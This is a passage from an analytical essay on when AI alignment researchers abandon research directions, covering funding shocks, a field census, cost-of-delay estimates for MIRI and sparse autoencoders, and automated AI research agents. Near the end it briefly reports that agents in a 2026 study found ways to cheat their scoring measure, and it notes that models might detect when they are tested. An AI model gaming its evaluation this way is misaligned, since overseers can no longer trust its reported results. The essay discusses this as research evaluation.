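When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the FTX Future Fund collapsed too. The fund had promised well over $100 million to AI safety, biosecurity and other causes since February. Its staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The loss of funding had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research, so it could show which projects people would continue without the money.

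Redwood lost $6.6 million that the fund had granted but never paid, according to the 2023 critics. Redwood spent about that much in a year on its own research and operations. It survived, presumably because it also had $20 million from Open Philanthropy.

A month after the collapse, Buck Shlegeris began to doubt whether interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He attributes Redwood's exit from interpretability to disappointing research, and its test scores support him. But Redwood had also just lost a year's budget, which gave it another reason to look hard at its weaker projects, so this is a slightly less clear case of researchers leaving because of evidence.

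Other funders also stepped in, which makes the collapse less useful as a test. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost money. SFF's total more than doubled from 2022 to 2023, although almost $10 million of the 2023 figure came from a separate programme included in the announcement. Funders were probably most likely to rescue groups they already knew. If so, a project's survival depended on personal ties as well as on how much people believed in the research.

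Nobody seems to have tracked which of the fund's alignment grantees stopped. Someone could still do this by asking each recipient listed in its published grants what happened. It would be one of the few ways to find premature exits, because some of these researchers must have left promising work for non-scientific reasons.

### Grants that tolerate early failure

The best evidence for patient funding comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appointed in the mid-1990s. The institute funds people rather than projects and lets them change direction. Their first review comes after five years and is fairly lenient. Scientists who fail a review get about two more years of reduced support.

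The study compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but mostly relied on shorter government grants for specific projects. After adjusting for earlier achievements, it found that the institute's scientists published 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment.

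We would expect this pattern if patient grants encourage people to take bigger risks. But the institute picks scientists it considers exceptional, and gives them prestige and generous funding as well as time. The adjustment may not remove all of these differences, so patience may explain only part of the gap.

Patient funding can also include a stopping rule. The institute does end its support, but late and with something like an exit grant. It is harder to say whether an earlier rule would do more harm than good in alignment.

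Suppose a team has five years. It can spend them all on one direction, or follow a strict rule and switch directions whenever a year passes without a milestone. As in the earlier example, each direction has a 40% chance of working, and each switch takes three months of retraining. The table shows the team's chance of reaching at least one milestone.

| Monthly chance of a milestone, if the direction works | Stay for five years | Move after each empty year |
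|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 74% |
| 1% | 18% | 17% |

The strict rule nearly doubles the team's chance of success when good directions produce results quickly, but makes almost no difference when they produce results slowly, because giving up many good directions offsets the benefit of leaving bad ones. In the slow case, the team's chance under the strict rule drops to 15% if retraining takes six months instead of three.

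These numbers probably make the strict rule look better for theory than it is. They are based on the assumptions that the team can always find another equally promising direction, and that its fifth year in a direction is no more likely to succeed than its first. Theorists often spend years finding the right definitions before they can prove anything useful, so a team that switches every year might never get that far.

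Strict yearly stopping rules suit interpretability methods and other work that researchers can test quickly. Agent foundations and similar work needs longer grants, with reviewers checking whether it could still matter before very capable AI arrives. A five-year grant is a large risk if such AI may arrive in three years, because the work could finish too late to be useful.

Within one programme, ARIA now funds its mathematical tools as long-term bets until the end of 2027, while its new cybersecurity teams will work in eight-week cycles and have outside experts attack what they build.

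## Counting abandoned directions and estimating the cost of delay

Grant records show who received money, but not how many people worked on each research direction or when they left. The closest thing alignment has to a census is the annual index of technical work, which has editions for 2023, 2024 and 2025. It lists the active agendas its compilers can find and, for most agendas, includes their guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time people count as one.

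### What changed between 2023 and 2025

| Work | FTEs in 2023 | FTEs in 2024 | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Part of a larger entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | No entry | No entry | 30–60 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No separate entry | 10–50 | 2–20 |
| Tests of what models can and will do | About 60 | More than 100 | A whole section, no single figure |
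| AI with mathematical safety guarantees | About 6, in two entries | 10–50, in one entry | One entry |

Work on SAEs seems to have grown even though Google DeepMind's team stepped back from it in March 2025. The 2025 *Sparse Coding* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that 50 to 100 people worked on SAEs in the year to November 2025.

Some of the entry's more than 40 papers reported the negative results, including the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the estimate of 50 to 100 people is not a count of those who ignored them. Other researchers changed their approach but stayed in interpretability. *Pragmatic interpretability*, a new entry in 2025, has an estimated 30 to 60 people but only three papers, one of which is the Google DeepMind team's account of its new approach. The same person can appear in several entries, so adding the two estimates would count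 some people twice.

Work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, seems to have shrunk. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that 2 to 20 people work on it, compared with 10 to 50 previously. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, which had championed this work, in May 2024, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) finds no named successor to it at the company. But the review lists at least two papers on the topic under a different heading, on using AI models to improve other models, so part of the decline may reflect a change in how the work is classified.

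### Why a missing entry may not be an exit

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes its test for including an agenda as "vibes". Its compilers started from the previous year's list, set aside agendas with no public output and looked through popular posts on the Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025.

The 2025 edition was more careful. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the compilers used software to collect more than 3,000 links and asked people from most of the apparently inactive agendas whether the list had missed anything. The finished edition has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The compilers attribute the increase to a more thorough search and to growth in the field, which they put at around 20% a year. A more thorough search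 can therefore make an agenda seem to have grown even if it hasn't.

They also reorganised the list in 2025 so that entries depend less on who leads the work and more on the kind of solution it offers. An entry named after a person or group can therefore disappear while the work continues.

Some apparent exits are compilers' mistakes. The first version of the 2024 edition left out Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts. The compilers restored his entry after he commented that he was still working on the topic. Without his comment, he would have appeared to have quit.

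Other entries merge. The 2023 edition had separate entries for two plans to make AI systems prove that their actions are safe, with a note expressing hope that the plans would combine. By 2024 they shared an entry.

Even the 2024 edition's "graveyard" of inactive work contains few abandoned directions. Four of its five main items are research groups (an institute, teams and a laboratory) rather than directions. One of these, David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, is listed elsewhere in the same edition as active at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The fifth item is a project on how language models affect one another, which had about four people in 2023. A year later the compilers added a section on systems with many AI agents and included the project's group in it.

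Real exits can also go unrecorded. Five small entries from 2023, covering roughly ten people, don't appear in the 2024 edition, not even in the graveyard. One of these groups had published a post-mortem. Stuart Armstrong, the researcher behind another, appears under two headings in the 2025 edition.

The index can help find possible exits, but someone then has to ask the researchers what happened. It can't measure how often researchers abandon directions.

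### How hard directions can lose people

A direction can also shrink because people can't make progress on it, even if nobody has shown it is wrong. The alignment theorist John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that this has happened across much of the field. He compares most researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

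Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on getting an AI system to report what it knows internally, the problem behind the earlier example of the stolen diamond. After a few months she realises that she has no idea how to make progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon has some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob's results bring nobody closer to solving the central problems, but funders can see that Bob is producing something more easily than they can tell whether it helps.

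Differences in how often people leave can quickly change what a field works on. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 60% of those on hard problems leave because they have nothing to show, while 20% of those on easy problems leave. After three years, about 3 people remain on the hard problems and 26 on the easy ones. The hard problems' share of the group has fallen from half to about a ninth, without anyone learning which problems matter more.

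Wentworth also thinks that when researchers see no way into a hard problem, they turn to an easier one within seconds and justify the switch afterwards. Companies add their own pressure, because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will prefer a safety expert whose views allow it. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about as much technical knowledge as a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

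One reviewer of the post wrote that much of what Wentworth criticises is "correct prioritization by tractability". It makes sense to work where progress is possible, and Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The reviewer also thought Wentworth was mostly complaining that other researchers didn't share his taste for physics-like theory. Someone else argued that Alice had given up too soon, since a theoretical objection doesn't rule out a method that works well enough in practice.

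Leo Gao, who had trained SAEs at OpenAI, pointed out that most work in many fields is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. He gave the example of early papers on making language models larger. Many academics disliked or ignored them, but a few people persisted and the approach succeeded. This example also supports part of Wentworth's case, because it shows how badly a field's popular opinion can misjudge a direction.

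His model explains how a field could drift towards easy problems, but it doesn't show whether the drift does harm. That requires a separate argument that the hard problems are more valuable and that people could make progress on them. The model also gives a reason to be careful with the index, since a falling headcount in a hard direction is only weak evidence against that direction.

A prominent exit can also push people away from similar research. One commenter, whom MIRI had once supported, said that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. MIRI actually wrote that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. That claim is about time and doesn't show that the approach itself is wrong.

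### Estimating the cost of a delayed exit

The loss from a delayed exit depends on how many people stayed, how long they stayed after a defensible exit date, and how much the extra time was worth:

loss = people × years of delay × (1 − s − c)

Here s is the value of what survived from the late work, such as tools and skills, and c is the value of the chance that staying would have paid off. Both are fractions of what the same people would have produced in the best alternative. In the earlier example, eight researchers stayed eighteen months too long, which is 12 person-years. If s is 0.3 and c is 0.2, they lost 12 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.2) = 6 person-years.

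The table applies this to the research programme MIRI began in 2017 and kept private, and to SAEs. The fractions are guesses. The low and high columns combine the assumptions that make the loss small or large, so the actual loss is probably between them.

| Assumption | MIRI, low | MIRI, high | SAEs, low | SAEs, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the direction | 10 | 13 | 50 | 100 |
| Share of them who stayed too long | All | All | A quarter | Half |
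| Avoidable delay | 6 months | 19 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Value of the late work (s + c) | 50% | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| Loss in person-years | 2.5 | 16 | 2 | 53 |

MIRI had about 20 researchers at the end of 2019, and the estimates assume that half to two thirds of them worked on its private research programme. The longer delay runs from May 2019, when MIRI first published doubts about the programme's pace, to December 2020, when it announced that the programme had largely failed. The shorter delay starts 13 months later, to allow time for those doubts to become firm enough to act on.

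MIRI reports spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020. If the programme's share of the budget matched its share of the researchers, the loss was about $1 million on the low assumptions and $6.5 million on the high ones. The $6.5 million estimate assumes 2020 spending throughout, so it slightly overstates what MIRI spent in 2019.

The exit date affects the estimate more than any other number in the table. Moving it to May 2019 and changing nothing else raises the low estimate from about $1 million to $3 million. The estimate also assumes that MIRI's researchers had something better to do. MIRI's leaders doubted this, and if they were right, the loss was zero.

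Later events give their view some support. MIRI spent at least $10.8 million in total in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for a better plan. Some of that money paid for continuing research, so it wasn't all a loss. Still, MIRI may have lost more from having no good alternative ready than from taking too long to give up the old programme.

The estimates for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start in March 2025, when most of the negative results were public. The headcounts come from the 2025 edition of the index. The shares are lower than for MIRI because many people in the SAE entry were testing the method or using it for something else, rather than trying to improve it. Their late work also gets more credit because Anthropic and others still use SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour.

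The high estimate is 28 times the low one, and the assumed length of the delay contributes more to that gap than any other assumption. The index's figures stop in November 2025, and the high estimate assumes that just as many people continued until December 2026. If most of the people trying to improve SAEs left within six months, the high estimate would fall from 53 person-years to 15.

At MIRI's 2020 rate of about $385,000 per researcher, 53 person-years would have cost roughly $20 million. That is less than 4% of the about $550 million that the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025. The lost time matters more because the field is shorter of researchers than of money.

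These figures leave out the time before March 2025, when better planning could have produced the evidence sooner. If the negative results had arrived six months earlier, the 10 to 50 people in the 2024 entry could have spent 5 to 25 person-years differently, although some of that work would have been worth doing anyway.

### Directions that people left too early

A team that leaves a direction too early may delay a useful result for everyone, which is a different loss from the time a team loses by staying too long. The clearest candidates for such delays are ideas that some researchers dropped or neglected and others later found useful.

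Anthropic's work on supervising a model through its written reasoning became less visible in 2024, but several organisations were pursuing the approach a year later. If ten more people had worked on it throughout 2024 and achieved twice as much as they did elsewhere, the field would have gained the equivalent of ten person-years of their other work.

There may also have been no gain. The 2024 edition dates the arrival of "reasoning" models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, to September of that year. Before then, models produced much less written reasoning to supervise, and methods designed for them might not have worked on the new ones. Anthropic may also have continued the work privately.

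Redwood's adversarial training is a similar case. Greenblatt thinks a more practical classifier was perhaps possible in 2022 or 2023. If six people had spent a year on it and done twice as much good as they did elsewhere, the field would have gained the equivalent of six person-years of work. The gain would have been small if the classifier had arrived before many people were attacking chatbots.

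Factored cognition, Ought's idea of splitting hard questions into small ones, is a more doubtful case. The 2024 edition asks whether the new reasoning models were its "revenge", because they also work through a problem in steps. But Ought wanted people to be able to check every step. Better answers show that the steps help the model, but not that a person can use them to catch its mistakes.

The project on how language models affect one another is a better example of a subject that researchers quickly returned to. Its four researchers hoped to study manipulation and conflict among groups of models, partly because groups are sometimes easier to predict than individuals. If they stopped for a year, and their work would have been 50% more valuable than what they did instead, the field lost the equivalent of about two person-years of work.

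These rough figures total at most 18 person-years, compared with 69 for the two delayed exits on the high assumptions. That doesn't show that alignment researchers abandon directions too late more often than too early, because most premature exits leave no record.

One missed success could also outweigh everything in the table. If one of the five small agendas that disappeared after 2023 would have produced a result worth 100 person-years, its loss would exceed the high estimates for MIRI and SAEs combined. Most small agendas probably wouldn't have produced anything that valuable, but the possibility is a reason to spend a few days asking the ten or so researchers who worked on these five why they stopped and whether anyone should try again.

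### What automated researchers change

AI agents can now test some alignment ideas quickly enough to change how long researchers need to stay with a direction. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a study in which agents researched how to supervise AI systems smarter than people (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). According to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), the agents did much better than human researchers and recovered 97% of the performance gap they were trying to close. They also found ways to cheat the measure.

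A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours.

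For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If training raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, it closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of another gets √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

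For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten problems.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. But the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

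The agents are also cheap, at about $4 an hour each in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for eight hours, though this excludes the cost of the computers that trained the models.

For directions with good benchmarks, this should reduce both kinds of error. A team with a new way to make models more honest can find out within days whether it beats the alternatives, before anyone has built a career on it. The team can also retry an abandoned method whenever better models appear. Negative results are less likely to go unrecorded, because each agent has to write a short paper describing its method before it sees the score. Redwood took several months to give up its simpler adversarial-training tasks, and agents could now do much of that kind of work in a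 week.

Faster tests would have changed the estimates for MIRI and SAEs much less. The SAE estimate counts people who stayed after the negative results were public, and who therefore already had the evidence. Agents could have run the earlier experiments sooner, but somebody would still have had to think of comparing SAEs with a simple probe. MIRI's programme had no benchmark for agents to improve on.

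Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They chose problems where a benchmark can measure whether a method works, and contrast these with problems such as getting a model to report what it knows, which Alice gave up on in Wentworth's example. A person has to judge the results on the second kind of problem, and may not notice an agent's mistakes. Turning a hard problem into a score doesn't necessarily solve this, as the cheating in the April study shows.

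Even on measurable problems, a good score can be misleading if the benchmark is too narrow. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve scores on a single benchmark, the resulting methods didn't generalise. Using several benchmarks helped, but all of them tested fairly small models. A method that makes a small model more honest might still fail on a model that can detect when it is being tested.

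Cheap agents could worsen or ease Wentworth's selection problem, depending on whether funders reward the number of results or ask which questions the agents can't answer. Someone in Bob's position can now produce 150 scored results in two days, while Alice still has nothing to show. But a funder that can get Bob's results for $4 an hour has less reason to pay Bob and more reason to pay Alice.

Agents also increase the output lost by staying too long in a direction where they don't help. Suppose a researcher's late work is worth half of what they could do elsewhere, so each month of delay loses half a month's output. If agents double the researcher's productivity elsewhere but add nothing to the old direction, the loss triples to one and a half months' output at the original rate. A theorist whose work agents can't yet speed up therefore has more reason to reconsider than in 2024, even if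 the theory looks as promising as it did then.
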